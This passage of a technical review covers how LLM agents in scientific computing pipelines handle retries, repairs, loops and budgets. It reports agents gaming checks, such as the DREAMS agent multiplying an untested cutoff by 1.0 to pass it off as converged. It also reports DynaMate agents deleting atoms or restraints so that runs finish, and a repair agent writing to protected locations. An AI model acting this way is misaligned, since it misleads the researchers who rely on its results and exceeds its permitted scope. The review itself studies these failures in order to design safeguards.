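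Li's experiments strongly support using keys. Originally, only two of the simulated services accepted them. Once every action that needed a key could take one, agents used keys in 98% of runs without any change to the prompt, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. Of 56 other retries where the first attempt had no key, 68% caused duplicates. In two more, the agent made up a new key, and both caused duplicates.

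### RetryBench and the misleading key

A model that handles keys itself can pick the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with four software tasks, such as creating a release or opening an issue. In each task, a call had timed out and a status check had returned "not_found". The prompt said that the check could be out of date and that the original call might still take effect. It also gave the original call's key and said that repeating the request with that key was safe.

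The model chose one of five actions: retry without a key, retry with a key, wait, declare the task complete, or leave it unresolved. A simulator then ran this choice in three hidden situations that all fitted the evidence, in which the original call had failed for good, was still running, or had succeeded without yet being visible. Liu and colleagues counted a retry as justified only if a valid key protected it or there was proof that the first call could never take effect, so an unprotected retry counted as a mistake even in the situation where it happened to work.

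Some prompts also contained a second key, which was useless for this request. GPT-5.6 Luna's choices depended heavily on how the prompt described it:

| Description of the useless key | Retried with the valid key | Retried with the useless key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
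| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

With three other phrasings of each kind, Luna used the valid key in 113 of 120 cases when the useless key had a neutral name, but in only 27 of 120 when the useless key's name included "recovery key". That wording probably suggested that the useless key was the one to use. The warning "not a recommendation" caused no wrong retries, but with it Luna often gave up even though a safe retry was available. Counting only duplicates would not have revealed this problem.

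GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the valid key in all 40 cases under every description, but this doesn't make them safe in general. In Li's longer tasks, where most services accepted no key, Sol duplicated 65% of delayed requests. RetryBench is also narrow, with four invented tasks, one decision per run and the models' extended reasoning switched off.

In a further test without a key, Liu and colleagues varied the order of the options. GPT-5.4 and Terra chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when that option was listed first. The models usually retried, although no retry was justified. An orchestrator that stores the key and attaches it automatically removes the model's choice of key and the influence of the key's description.

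### Should failed attempts stay in the model's context?

Retrying a job can change the model's next decision even though the job is unchanged, because agents normally keep each failed attempt in their context. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) argues that keeping these failed attempts harms later ones, an effect it calls context contamination.

Yang models a task as T steps that must all succeed. In the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀. After any failed attempt, the probability rises to a higher value, ε₁, and stays there. A first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and each later one with p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The probability of success within K attempts is

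P(K) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

The model assumes that steps fail independently, that a second failure adds no further contamination, and that all tasks are equally hard. If clearing the context restores ε₀, a clean restart is always better. Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry.

The evidence comes from Verdent, a coding system that solved 76.1% of the tasks in a software benchmark at the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If the attempts had been independent, three would have solved 98.6%. Yang's formula gives 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%. With an assumed eight steps per task, the error rate per step would then be 7.1 times as high after a failure. The match is weak evidence for the formula, because Yang chose p₁ to reproduce that one figure.

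Persistent task difficulty can also explain this figure, without any contamination. If about 72% of the tasks that failed at first were beyond the system's ability, and each retry had a 50% chance of solving any of the others, the system would also reach about 81%. Yang's comparison data support this explanation. USEagent, another coding system, started each attempt afresh but solved only 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, when it would have solved 86.7% if the attempts had been independent. Yang attributes that gap to differences in difficulty between tasks but leaves them out of the model. The paper's estimate that clean restarts would solve 21% more tasks is therefore probably much too high.

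*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) offers more direct evidence that failed attempts can do harm, though only for very small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan measured how likely a model was to repeat a failed call, compared with three alternatives. Recording the call and its error message raised the average probability of a repeat from 6% to 54%. Most of the increase came from the call's exact text, which the models tended to copy. The wording of the error message made little difference.

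Yet clearing the context backfired. Gumaan let a model with half a billion parameters work on 24 office tasks and counted how many of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier ones:

| What happened after a failed call | Exact repeats | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error stayed in the context | 31% | 42% |
| An instruction not to repeat failed calls was added | 24% | 58% |
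| The software deleted the call and the error | 80% | 33% |
| A short description of the failure replaced the call | 16% | 33% |
| The software blocked the exact text of failed calls | 8% | 42% |

The model always chose the most likely next word, so the same context led it to the same mistake. Random sampling would introduce some variation, but a model with no record of its mistake could still repeat it. Reducing repeats did not increase the number of solved tasks, because the model had other weaknesses, such as writing that it had done something instead of calling the tool. The copying effect weakened as model size increased, and Gumaan did not test whether it exists in large models.

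Some evidence also favors keeping the history. Woo and colleagues tested two models on 30 failures from real coding sessions, with the failed call either kept in the history or deleted. Both versions included the same note about the error. One model acted correctly in 57.8% of cases when the call was kept and 45.6% when it was deleted. For the other model, the figures were 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The note included the call's arguments and the error, so this was a milder test than clearing the context completely.

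For a scientific pipeline, a reasonable compromise is to remove long logs and abandoned reasoning but keep a short record of each failure. It might read: "Two identical relaxations on 8 nodes with density mixing 0.7 did not converge, and the energy oscillated." The record should include the settings because a model told only that the calculation failed may choose 0.7 again. The orchestrator should write the record from the inputs and the error code, since a summary by the model could carry a wrong diagnosis into the next attempt.

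## Repairing a failed calculation

A calculation that fails to converge will usually fail again if it is rerun unchanged, so a repair has to change something, such as a numerical setting, a damaged file or the plan itself. The repair has to remove the error without changing the question the calculation is meant to answer.

### Handlers written by experts

Custodian, the package that watches single runs, repairs them with fixed rules. Materials Project's *custodian.vasp.handlers module* documents the rules for VASP. Each handler checks for a known sign of trouble and then edits the input files, and Custodian reruns the job. The main handler searches VASP's output for the messages of 35 kinds of error, such as "TOO FEW BANDS". Other handlers look at numbers or at the age of a file:

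| Sign of trouble | Correction |
|---|---|
| The SCF cycle ran out of iterations in each of the last 10 ionic steps | Try the next algorithm on a fixed list, or kill the job |
| The total energy is positive | Switch from the fast algorithm to the normal one, or kill the job |
| The output file has not changed for a set time | Switch from the fast algorithm to the normal one |
| The material is a metal, but the relaxation used a smearing method meant for semiconductors | Rerun with smearing settings for metals |
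| Smearing contributes more than 1 meV per atom to the energy | Reduce the smearing width |

Smearing lets electrons partly fill the energy levels near the highest occupied one, which helps calculations on metals converge. The two smearing rules catch runs that could otherwise finish normally with unsuitable settings.

Handlers use no tokens, and they correct the same error the same way each time, which helps keep thousands of results comparable. They can also be very effective. *LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a molecular DFT workflow in which automated correction cut failures from 25.1% to 1.2% over more than 12,000 calculations, though the handlers of Huber and colleagues achieved a much smaller reduction.

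According to AiiDA-VASP's *Source code for aiida_vasp.workchains.v2.vasp*, the workflow relaunches a calculation once after a failure that no handler recognises, and aborts after two such failures in a row. AiiDA-CatMat, which translated Custodian's handlers for use in AiiDA, provides instructions for writing handlers for new situations.

An error message can also point to a symptom instead of the cause. If VASP moves the atoms too far in each step, the geometry gets steadily worse until the run crashes, often with an error from the routine that mixes densities. Custodian has a separate handler that looks for sudden rises in energy so it can correct the step size before the crash. Writing this rule required knowing that oversized steps can lead to the density-mixing error.

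Handlers' corrections also don't depend on the purpose of the study. One of Custodian's corrections switches VASP to a different way of computing derivatives, which can slightly change the results, according to the documentation. A small change may be harmless in a screening study but not in a comparison of two nearly equal values.

### Handing the diagnosis to a model

Unlike a handler, a language model can consider the study's goal when it diagnoses a failure. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) describes a system in which a supervisor plans a DFT study, one agent sets up the calculations and another runs them on a cluster. When a calculation fails to converge, the set-up agent calls a separate convergence agent, which reads the job's input, output and error files and recommends new settings.

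The separate agent keeps these long and varied files out of the set-up agent's context, because agents in long development runs lost track of their task history and ignored convergence results. Separation should also keep a wrong diagnosis from influencing later decisions. However, the convergence agent may not know about constraints that appear nowhere in the files, such as a requirement that a whole series of calculations share one setting. The published ablation removes the system's checks on numerical values but not the convergence agent, so it doesn't measure how much the separate context helps.

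The convergence agent's suggestions resemble those of an experienced user. For one system, it recommended reducing the density mixing from 0.7 to 0.3 because charge was moving back and forth between iterations. For another, it raised the limit from 200 to 300 iterations because the run was still making progress when it stopped. It also recommended wider smearing and a higher energy cutoff, which sets how finely the code can represent the electrons' wavefunctions. Unlike the first two changes, these affect the computed energy.

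In AutoDFT, Yang and colleagues use a recovery agent to repair failed steps. The orchestrator first moves the failed run's output files to an archive directory named after the attempt number, the type of failure and the time, so the next attempt can't overwrite them. The recovery agent then receives the recent convergence history, a summary of the output, the current settings, a short guide to common VASP problems and the record of earlier repairs to the same step. It returns new settings, a confidence score, a brief rationale and, if necessary, a note that the plan should change. Code rejects invalid or incomplete answers before the next run. That run can start from the failed run's last geometry.

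After three failed repairs, control passes to another agent, the reflector, which can restructure the rest of the plan. The reflector also reviews each step that converges, for example by checking whether a relaxed structure has kept its expected symmetry. It can accept the result, repeat the step with stricter settings, or change the plan by inserting, dropping or replacing steps.

The plan can change at most three times. In the published pseudocode, if the reflector requests a fourth change, the workflow accepts the current result and continues with the next step. This could turn a problem the system has already detected into a silent failure. Stopping and reporting the problem would be safer.

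Some earlier work tried to train models to recover from failures. *PALADIN* (2025) trains a model on tool-use runs with annotated recoveries. One of its baselines, trained only on successful runs, could not recover from failures, and another, trained on pairs of errors and corrections, could make only local fixes. AutoDFT and DREAMS instead use general models and supply domain knowledge through prompts and tools, which makes it easier to switch to a newer model.

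### Ladders of repairs

A model that is free to change anything may rewrite a script when it only needed to restore a file permission. Guo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *RADAgent*, limit this risk in a genomics pipeline, whose 16 steps turn raw DNA reads into a panel of genetic markers. When a step fails, its agent first tries a simple fix and a retry. The orchestrator then reruns the whole step from a clean state, and if that fails too, it should call a repair agent. This agent classifies the fault and applies exactly one repair, starting from the lowest suitable level:

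| Level | Repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | Restore a permission, create a directory or delete a stale file |
| 2 | Edit a path, an environment variable or a parameter |
| 3 | Correct the script |
| 4 | Write the script again |
| 5 | Delete corrupt outputs and rerun |
| 6 | Replace the tool, for instance a parallel program with a simple loop |

When each call makes only one repair, the log shows which change solved the problem. AiiDA-CatMat instead collects all the requested changes and applies them together, which may save a run but makes it harder to tell which one worked. RADAgent's rules also forbid the repair agent from changing the raw reads, the reference genome or the project's metadata.

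The 30-billion-parameter model did not always follow these rules. In nine past calls to the repair agent, it reported a fix six times, and only four of those six kept to a single repair. In two of the three cases it could not fix, it tried to write to protected locations.

Guo and colleagues also injected five faults with their output checker switched off. Three ended in correct repairs. In the fourth, a required file was missing and had no backup, and the orchestrator retried the step five times without calling the repair agent. In the fifth, the agent replaced a corrupt file with the wrong one and the step reported success. The checker might have missed this substitution even if it had been on, because it mainly tests whether files exist, contain data and have the right basic structure. In a broader test, it detected 39 of 87 faults.

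RADAgent's ladder ranks repairs by how much they change the software, which can differ from how much they change the scientific conclusions. Editing a parameter is only level 2, although Guo and colleagues note that filter settings alone can substantially change the conclusions drawn from the same reads. Correcting a syntax error is level 3 but may not affect the results.

Lee and Rondinelli (2026), in *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, order their ladder by diagnosis instead. Multireference methods describe molecules whose electrons don't fit a single arrangement. They require an active space, a small set of electrons and orbitals that the calculation treats in full detail. The agent, which uses Claude Opus 5, works through these rules in order:

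| Rule | Question for the agent |
|---|---|
| A | Did the job itself fail, for instance because a node died? |
| B | Did the initial SCF cycle fail to converge? |
| C | Did the multireference optimisation fail to converge? |
| D | Did it converge to the wrong electronic state? |
| E | Is the active space, or the number of states, too small? |
| F | Does the result strongly contradict the literature? |
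| G | Does the state involve very diffuse orbitals that need special treatment? |
| H | Does the result pass all the checks? |

Rules D to G apply to calculations that have already converged. Under rule D, for example, the agent looks for an orbital that the optimisation has moved out of the active space and replaced with an unrelated one. The number of orbitals is still correct after such a swap, but the calculation describes a different state. If the agent finds one, it swaps the orbitals back and reruns the calculation.

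The agent may overrule the ladder if it records its reason and bases it on something others can check in the output. It has eight attempts. If the same failure returns, the agent is instructed to treat this as evidence that the previous fix was wrong, not that the molecule is impossible to calculate.

On 558 excitation energies from 84 molecules, the ladder raised the share that the agent matched to the right reference state from 24.9% to 44.1%. The mean error fell from 0.373 to 0.339 eV, but for the 109 energies that the agent found both with and without the ladder, it rose slightly, from 0.242 to 0.268 eV. The ladder therefore helped the agent find more states, but not calculate the same states more accurately. The number of calculations rose from 131 to 576, about four more for each additional energy found.

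A correction that always applies is better placed in code than given as advice in a ladder. In a further test, the agent had to reproduce published calculations with a different program, which weights electronic states differently. The ladder included a note about this, but the agent still used weights that didn't match the published calculations for 56 states, and their average error was 45.1 meV. The average error was 8.1 meV for the 22 states where it corrected the weights.

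### One calculation on the ladder

Suppose the SCF cycle for a titanium dioxide surface with a water molecule runs out of iterations, and the energy swings back and forth without settling. After each iteration, the code mixes the input and output densities:

ρ_next = ρ_in + β(ρ_out − ρ_in)

Let e be the error in the input density, and suppose that the equations overcorrect it and return an error of −g·e. The error after mixing is then

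e_next = [1 − β(1 + g)]·e

With g = 2 and β = 0.7, the factor is −1.1, so the error changes sign and grows by 10% in every iteration. With β = 0.3, the factor is 0.1 and the error shrinks tenfold in every iteration. Other parts of the error, for which g is close to zero, shrink more slowly with the smaller β. Reducing them a millionfold takes 39 iterations instead of 12, which is why users don't always start with a small value.

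An invented repair could go as follows:

1. The scheduler reports a normal end, and the swings are not shrinking. The orchestrator therefore rules out an identical rerun and a higher iteration limit.
2. It archives the run and reduces β from 0.7 to 0.3. The swings stop, but the energy still changes by 0.001 eV per iteration, and the threshold is 0.000001 eV.
3. It switches to a mixing method for systems with large differences in density, such as a surface next to empty space. The cycle converges.
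4. The output shows a magnetic moment on one titanium atom, which the bare surface did not have. A second run from a different magnetic starting point converges to a non-magnetic state with an energy 0.2 eV lower. The orchestrator keeps this state because the study needs the lowest-energy one.

If step 3 had failed, the orchestrator could have tried wider smearing, but it would then have had to repeat the calculations for the bare surface and the water molecule with the same smearing. If wider smearing had also failed, it should have reported that the calculation failed.

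Changing β is a safe repair because ρ_out equals ρ_in at convergence, so β drops out of the equation. If the equation has several solutions, changing β can still lead to a different one, so the check in step 4 is necessary. Loosening the threshold to 0.001 eV in step 2 would have cleared the error immediately, but only by accepting an unconverged calculation.

### How often repairs succeed

Yang and colleagues tested AutoDFT on 34 tasks from VASP's official documentation. A task counted as solved if its outputs converged and passed the benchmark's checks. With GPT-5.2, AutoDFT solved 32 tasks (94.1%), compared with 82.4% for a version that planned everything in advance and 67.6% for fixed templates. A separate comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how much repair contributed. The figures are averages over three runs:

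| Version | Tasks solved | GPU-hours per task |
|---|---|---|
| Static plan with all settings chosen in advance | 76.5% | 12.4 |
| Static plan with model repair | 81.4% | 22.2 |
| Full AutoDFT | 91.2% | 22.6 |

Repair alone raised the success rate by 4.9 percentage points, or fewer than two tasks. This gain could be due to chance, since the rate with repair had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs. Each additional solved task took about 200 GPU-hours, or $400 at the paper's price of $2 per hour. The full system solved a further 9.8% of tasks with almost no extra GPU time and about 40 cents more in model use per task.

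The full system solved 82.4% of the tasks without the reflector, three tasks fewer than with it. Examining results after convergence may therefore help more than repairing crashes, although a difference of three tasks is weak evidence. Only two of the 31 successful Gemini runs in the main benchmark involved a repair, an early stop or a change of plan. So much of the full system's advantage probably came from choosing each step's settings after seeing the earlier results, which prevents some failures.

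Whether full AutoDFT cost less than the version that planned in advance depended on the model. Its cost per solved task was higher with GPT-5.2 (98 dollars versus 54) but lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (35 dollars versus 97) and Gemini (50 dollars versus 105).

Soleymanibrojeni, Aydin and colleagues (2025), in *GENIUS*, report a much larger effect of repair. Their system writes input files for Quantum ESPRESSO, another DFT code, from requests in plain language. After a crash, it searches a structured version of the manual for the terms in the error message, and a model corrects the file. Each model has three attempts before a stronger one starts again from the original template. Of 295 requests, 42 (14.2%) worked the first time. Repair fixed 193 of the other 253 (76.3%), bringing the total to 79.7%.

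The models were much older, and the low first-attempt success rate left many errors to repair. In one published example, the code crashed, and the system fixed the input and finished the run within about three minutes. Faults like this take far less time to repair than a relaxation that fails after ten hours. Many can be found without running a simulation. In a test by Vegh and colleagues, an agent that repaired inputs only after a failed run solved 71% of cases, while one that also checked inputs before submission solved all of them.

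GENIUS also has a weak definition of success. Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues count an input as valid if the program exits with code 0 and leaves no crash file. The 76.3% is therefore the share of failures that were followed by a completed run, and some of those runs may have calculated the wrong thing.

### Repairs that change the science

The main objection to automatic repair is that the easiest way to clear an error may be to change the problem. An agent that has to make a program finish can loosen a threshold, remove a difficult atom or drop a constraint. The program then finishes without reporting an error, although the original problem remains unsolved.

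Guilbert, Masschelein and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMate*, tested an agent that simulates proteins and the small molecules that bind to them. They misnamed a chlorine atom in an input file, so the preparation software rejected the molecule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini corrected the name in all three of their runs. In one run with another model, the agent deleted the chlorine atom. The software replaced it with a hydrogen atom, and the simulation finished with a different molecule.

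Another protein needed restraints, forces that hold its atoms near their starting positions while the surrounding water settles. The restraint files contained errors, so Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.1 removed the restraints, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a new file that left out some of the atoms. All three simulations finished, but none had prepared the protein properly. Guilbert and colleagues measured accuracy by whether each step produced its required files, which alone would not reveal the problem. These models are now old, but a stronger model could make the same choice if its only goal is a finished run.

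AutoDFT's results are consistent with a similar problem. On 16 materials for which all three models produced values, GPT-5.2's band gaps differed from the reference values by 0.80 eV on average, compared with 0.46 eV for Gemini and 0.30 eV for Claude Sonnet. Repairs, early stops and changes of plan were also most common with GPT-5.2, occurring in 62.5% of its successful band-gap runs, compared with 35.0% for Gemini and 10.5% for Sonnet. But poor initial settings could explain both the larger errors and the more frequent repairs. The pattern also doesn't hold for formation energies, where GPT-5.2 had the smallest error.

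Even a change that makes one calculation more accurate can spoil a comparison. Suppose water binds to a surface with an energy of −0.80 eV when all three calculations use the same cutoff. A repair raises the cutoff for the surface with water, which lowers that total energy by 0.50 eV. If the other two energies stay as they were, the subtraction gives −1.30 eV, although all three calculations have converged. An orchestrator can reduce this risk by sorting changes according to their effect:

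| Change | Possible effect | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing, algorithm, iteration limit | The calculation may settle in another state | Let the agent make the change, then check the state |
| Cutoff, smearing, sampling mesh | The energy shifts | Repeat every calculation in the comparison with the new setting |
| Convergence threshold | The result may be unfinished | Never go below the accuracy that the user requires |
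| Atoms, charge, restraints, physical model | The calculation answers another question | Ask the user |

Some systems enforce part of this in code. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* recalculates published structures with the DFT code SIESTA, using an agent that cannot switch to coarser settings. The agent can only choose a finer mesh, a larger basis set (the functions that represent the electrons) or denser sampling, or stop. For convergence, the system requires two successive calculations to agree within 5 meV per atom in energy and 0.5% in the size of the crystal's repeating unit.

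The ban prevents an agent from clearing an error by lowering the numerical accuracy. It would not prevent the inconsistent cutoffs in the water example, because the higher cutoff requires more computation. It also does not cover a missing atom or the wrong magnetic state. And it could block a useful repair, since experts often relax a difficult structure with faster, less accurate settings before the final calculation.

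The study hardly tested the ban. In the main campaign, the agent chose a finer mesh in all 24 calls, so it never proposed a setting that needed less computation. The agent that diagnoses failed calculations never ran, because every SCF cycle converged.

DREAMS traces each number to the calculation that produced it. In a study of carbon monoxide on platinum, a test of cutoffs from 40 to 80 rydberg did not converge, so the tool did not recommend a value. The agent then tried to register 80 as a result by passing it through a formula that returned it unchanged and, after that was refused, by multiplying it by 1.0. A model acting as a judge rejected both attempts. The agent then extended the test and found that 95 rydberg was sufficient, and the system repeated the other calculations with that cutoff. The final energy difference was within 2 meV of a human expert's result.

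In this case the checks prevented a false claim of convergence, but full checking used about 13 times as many input tokens. The judges can also disagree. One accepted an untested value for the empty space above the surface, and another rejected it after the calculations had finished. A further test showed that the value was adequate, but the system still repeated the calculations with a smaller value that had been tested. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't establish that a result is physically correct.

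As a simpler addition to these checks, code can compare a repaired run's inputs with the originals when the run finishes and attach every difference to the result. This would reveal the missing chlorine atom, the dropped restraints and a loosened threshold, whether or not the agent mentioned them. In the chlorine case, the agent did report the deletion in its final summary, but a later program that reads only the energy would have missed it.

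Comparing inputs can't show that a calculation has drifted to a different structure or state, so the result needs checking too. The SIESTA study left out its comparison for one boron–nitrogen material because two sides of the repeating unit that should have been equal differed by 5.8% after relaxation. Neither check helps if the original input is wrong. In the same study, the pipeline assigned the lattice constant of a silicon–sulphur compound to pure silicon, and only manual inspection revealed the mistake.

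## Detecting and stopping loops

An agent can keep repairing a calculation without getting closer to a result. A limit on failed retries stops the simplest loops, but an agent can also loop through calls that all succeed, and a job can restart repeatedly without any decision by a model. The orchestrator has to detect the lack of progress and stop the work, ideally without killing runs that would have succeeded.

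### Four ways to go round in circles

In the simplest loop, an agent repeats identical calls. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters had to find the torque that a steel rod inside an aluminium tube can bear. Its first six calls computed the geometry, the stiffnesses and the stresses for one trial torque. The other 44 calls alternated between the same two stress calculations, with the same inputs, until the run reached its limit of 50 rounds. None of the repeated calls failed, so a limit on failed attempts would not have stopped them.

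An agent can also loop by repeatedly calling the same tool with slightly changed arguments. This is probably more common, since strictly identical repeats were rare in Kraishan's tests, and it is harder to recognise because each call is different. Möller and colleagues cite a catalyst search in which a language model with a budget of 160 experiments kept to a narrow set of formulations. A team of experts with the same budget tried more varied formulations and found a catalyst that was more active on average.

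When several agents share a study, two of them can undo each other's work. For example, one might reduce the smearing because the energy isn't accurate enough, and the other might raise it again because the SCF cycle no longer converges. Each change is reasonable, and from its own point of view, neither agent is repeating a mistake.

Finally, a scheduler or workflow manager can keep restarting a job that is bound to fail, without involving a model. This happened in the study by Fei and colleagues, where a relaxation restarted endlessly on a busy GPU, and a corrupted checkpoint can cause the same kind of loop. These loops use no tokens, so a limit on model use won't stop them.

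### How often agents escape

SciAgentGym, published in February 2026, gives agents 1,780 tools from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Its benchmark has 259 tasks, and a task counts as solved only if every sub-question is right. Shen and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and analysed what the models did after 6,617 errors:

| Measure | Definition | Median |
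|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The next action differs from the failed one | 32.9% |
| Tuning | The next call succeeds, given that the model kept the tool and changed the arguments | 6.6% |
| Switching | The next action succeeds, given that the model changed the tool or strategy | 15.3% |
| Loop escape | The next action is not an identical call that fails again | 35.7% |

By these definitions, loop escape can exceed adaptation only when some identical repeats succeed. The medians differ by 2.8 percentage points, and about 67% of errors led to an identical repeat, so roughly one repeat in 25 worked. This is only an estimate, because the two medians may come from different models. But the estimate is consistent with tools that mostly run the same calculation on the same input, where nearly every fault is persistent.

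The models repeated themselves far more often in Shen and colleagues' tests than in Kraishan's. Part of the gap comes from Shen and colleagues counting every repeat after an error, while Kraishan looked for three identical calls in a row. Weaker models probably explain some of the rest.

A high number of tool calls is a poor sign of a loop unless the orchestrator also checks what the calls achieved, because hard tasks also need more calls. The correlation between the number of calls and success was only −0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation. If each data point is one of the 19 models in the results, a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance. The link looks stronger than it is when only Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5 are compared. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls per task and solved 23.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and solved 41.3%, but GPT-5 is also better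 than a small model in many other ways.

Shen and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to recover from errors. When a tool call failed while they were generating training data, they corrected its inputs, ran it again and kept both calls in the example. The model solved 30.1% of tasks after training with these examples and 26.6% after training on error-free runs only. The difference is about nine tasks, so it could be due to chance. In materials science, the version trained without error examples did better (14.7% against 9.1%). Training on unrelated tools such as calendars and web search lowered the overall rate to 18.5%.

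### Three detectors on four invented traces

The traces below all come from an imaginary study of a titanium dioxide surface. In the first two, the density oscillates until the SCF cycle reaches its limit of 200 iterations. The percentages show how much the oscillations grow per iteration. In the third, no energy satisfies both agents. In the fourth, the agent submits one job, and the scheduler carries out every later step.

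| Step | Identical call | Changed arguments | Two agents | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mixing 0.70, +10% | Mixing 0.70, +10% | Agent 1 sets smearing to 0.05 eV | Job crashes at ionic step 12 |
| 2 | Mixing 0.70, +10% | Mixing 0.69, +7% | Agent 2 sets it to 0.20 eV | Restarted job crashes at ionic step 12 |
| 3 | Mixing 0.70, +10% | Mixing 0.68, +4% | Agent 1 sets it to 0.05 eV | The same |
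| 4 | Mixing 0.70, +10% | Mixing 0.67, +1% | Agent 2 sets it to 0.20 eV | The same |

A call counter fires when the same tool with the same arguments occurs three times within the last ten calls. A workspace detector computes a hash from the input files and accepted results after each step, and fires the second time the hash matches an earlier one. A progress detector fires after three steps in a row without a new best value of some chosen quantity. Here that quantity is the growth of the swings, the number of accepted energies or the furthest ionic step. If the traces continue in the same way, the detectors fire as follows:

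| Detector | Identical call | Changed arguments | Two agents | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call counter | Step 3 | Never | Step 5 | Never |
| Workspace hash | Step 3 | Never | Step 4 | Step 3, if it runs after each restart |
| Progress | Step 4 | Never | Step 4 | Step 4, if it runs after each restart |

The call counter needs its window of ten calls because a loop can alternate between different calls. In the torque problem of Shen and colleagues, the agent alternated between two stress calculations, so a counter that looks only for consecutive repeats would have missed the loop. The call counter also has to convert units before comparing calls. It can give false alarms, for example when an agent makes the same call every hour to check whether a job has finished. The orchestrator can exempt the status-checking tool or, better, wake the agent when the job ends.

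The workspace hash catches the conflict between the two agents one step earlier than the counter. It would also work if the agents made their changes through different tools, which would defeat the counter. But the hash must exclude timestamps, logs and the archives of failed runs, because these differ after every attempt. It also misses any loop that keeps creating something new. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to scan a hobbyist network and repeatedly applied the same template for cloud servers. Each application added another copy of the servers, so the state never recurred, but a call counter could have caught the repeated request. The hash can also raise a false alarm. An agent that reads three output files in a row gains information but leaves the workspace unchanged, so the detector should skip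 steps that only read.

The progress detector comes closest to measuring whether the agent is advancing the task, but someone has to choose which quantity to track for each task, and a bad choice hides the loop. In the server incident, the number of running servers rose with every step, so tracking that number would have made the loop look like progress. An agent can also improve the chosen number by changing the problem, for instance by deleting the atom with the largest force to lower the maximum force.

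No detector fires on the trace with changed arguments, which is correct in this case. With the mixing formula and g = 2 from the earlier repair example, the swings start to shrink at a mixing of 0.66. At 0.64 they shrink by 8% per iteration, which reduces the error a millionfold in 166 iterations, so the seventh attempt converges. The agent still wastes iterations, since six runs of 200 fail first and a mixing of 0.3 would have needed only 39. If smaller mixing values did not help and the swings kept growing by 10% per iteration, the call counter and the workspace hash would still not fire, but the progress detector would fire at step 4, so it is the only one of the three that distinguishes the useful search from the futile one.

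For the scheduler's loop, the detector's location matters more than its type. The agent made only one call, so a detector inside the agent's loop has no repeated calls to count. The orchestrator has to record every restart under the same job and compare how far each one got.

### Caps on steps, time and money

A detector can miss a loop, so a pipeline also needs limits that apply whatever the cause. Shen and colleagues allowed 50 rounds of tool use per attempt, 30 seconds per tool call, 300 seconds per request to the model and 20 minutes per task. Fifty tool calls of 30 seconds would take 25 minutes, so the task limit can end a slow run before the round limit does.

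A cap on steps is easy to enforce but treats all steps as equal. Fifty steps may mean fifty file reads or fifty relaxations of ten hours each. For simulations, the cap should therefore apply to computing time or money, and the orchestrator should check it before each call:

spent + reserved + worst-case cost of the next call ≤ budget

Suppose a study has a budget of 60 GPU-hours. It has used 35, and a running job may use another 10. The agent requests two GPUs for ten hours, which could bring the total to 35 + 10 + 20 = 65 GPU-hours, so the orchestrator rejects the request. If it compared only the 35 GPU-hours already used with the budget, it would let the job start. When a job ends early, the orchestrator releases the rest of that job's reserved GPU-hours.

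Each failed step needs its own recovery budget within the total, a fixed limit on the attempts, time or money spent recovering from it. Otherwise, repairing one difficult surface can use up the computing time meant for all the others. The limit has to cover every layer of software that retries, including the scheduler.

A cloud provider's spending alert can't replace the check before the call. According to InfoQ, Amazon's budget alerts rely on billing data that can be up to 24 hours late. The operator of the network-scanning agent noticed the problem a day later, when Amazon charged the operator's card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. People in that network's community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. InfoQ recommends setting alerts on server launches, which the provider records within minutes, and banning large machines in accounts that agents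 use. Usage is easier to track on a cluster because the orchestrator can add up the requested node-hours as it submits each job.

### Circuit breakers

A cap belongs to one task or study. A circuit breaker belongs to a tool, and every task that uses the tool shares it. It has three states:

| State | What happens to a call | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The call goes to the tool | Several failures in a short time open the breaker |
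| Open | The orchestrator rejects the call at once | After a waiting period, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | One trial call goes through, and the orchestrator rejects the rest | Success closes the breaker, and failure opens it again |

Suppose an agent screens 1,000 structures and the licence server for the simulation code goes down. If each structure is allowed three attempts, up to 3,000 runs can fail without any structure exceeding its limit. A circuit breaker that blocks new calls after five failures and allows one trial every 30 minutes would prevent nearly all of these failures, though calls already under way may still fail. The trial should be a short calculation, such as the energy of one water molecule, so that a failed trial doesn't take hours.

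The circuit breaker should count only failures that suggest a fault in the tool or the machine, such as a lost node or an unreachable server. If non-convergence also counted, a few difficult lanthanide compounds could block the code for every other material. The rejection message should include the fact that the tool is unavailable and the time of the next trial, because an agent that gets only "call failed" may start changing its inputs.

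A circuit breaker that counts only error messages doesn't trip when a tool returns wrong numbers without an error. It can also count failed physics checks, but then the orchestrator has to rule out bad inputs as the cause. A breaker also doesn't stop a loop of successful calls, such as the 44 stress calculations or the copies of the cloud servers.

### A paused campaign and a $50,000 bill

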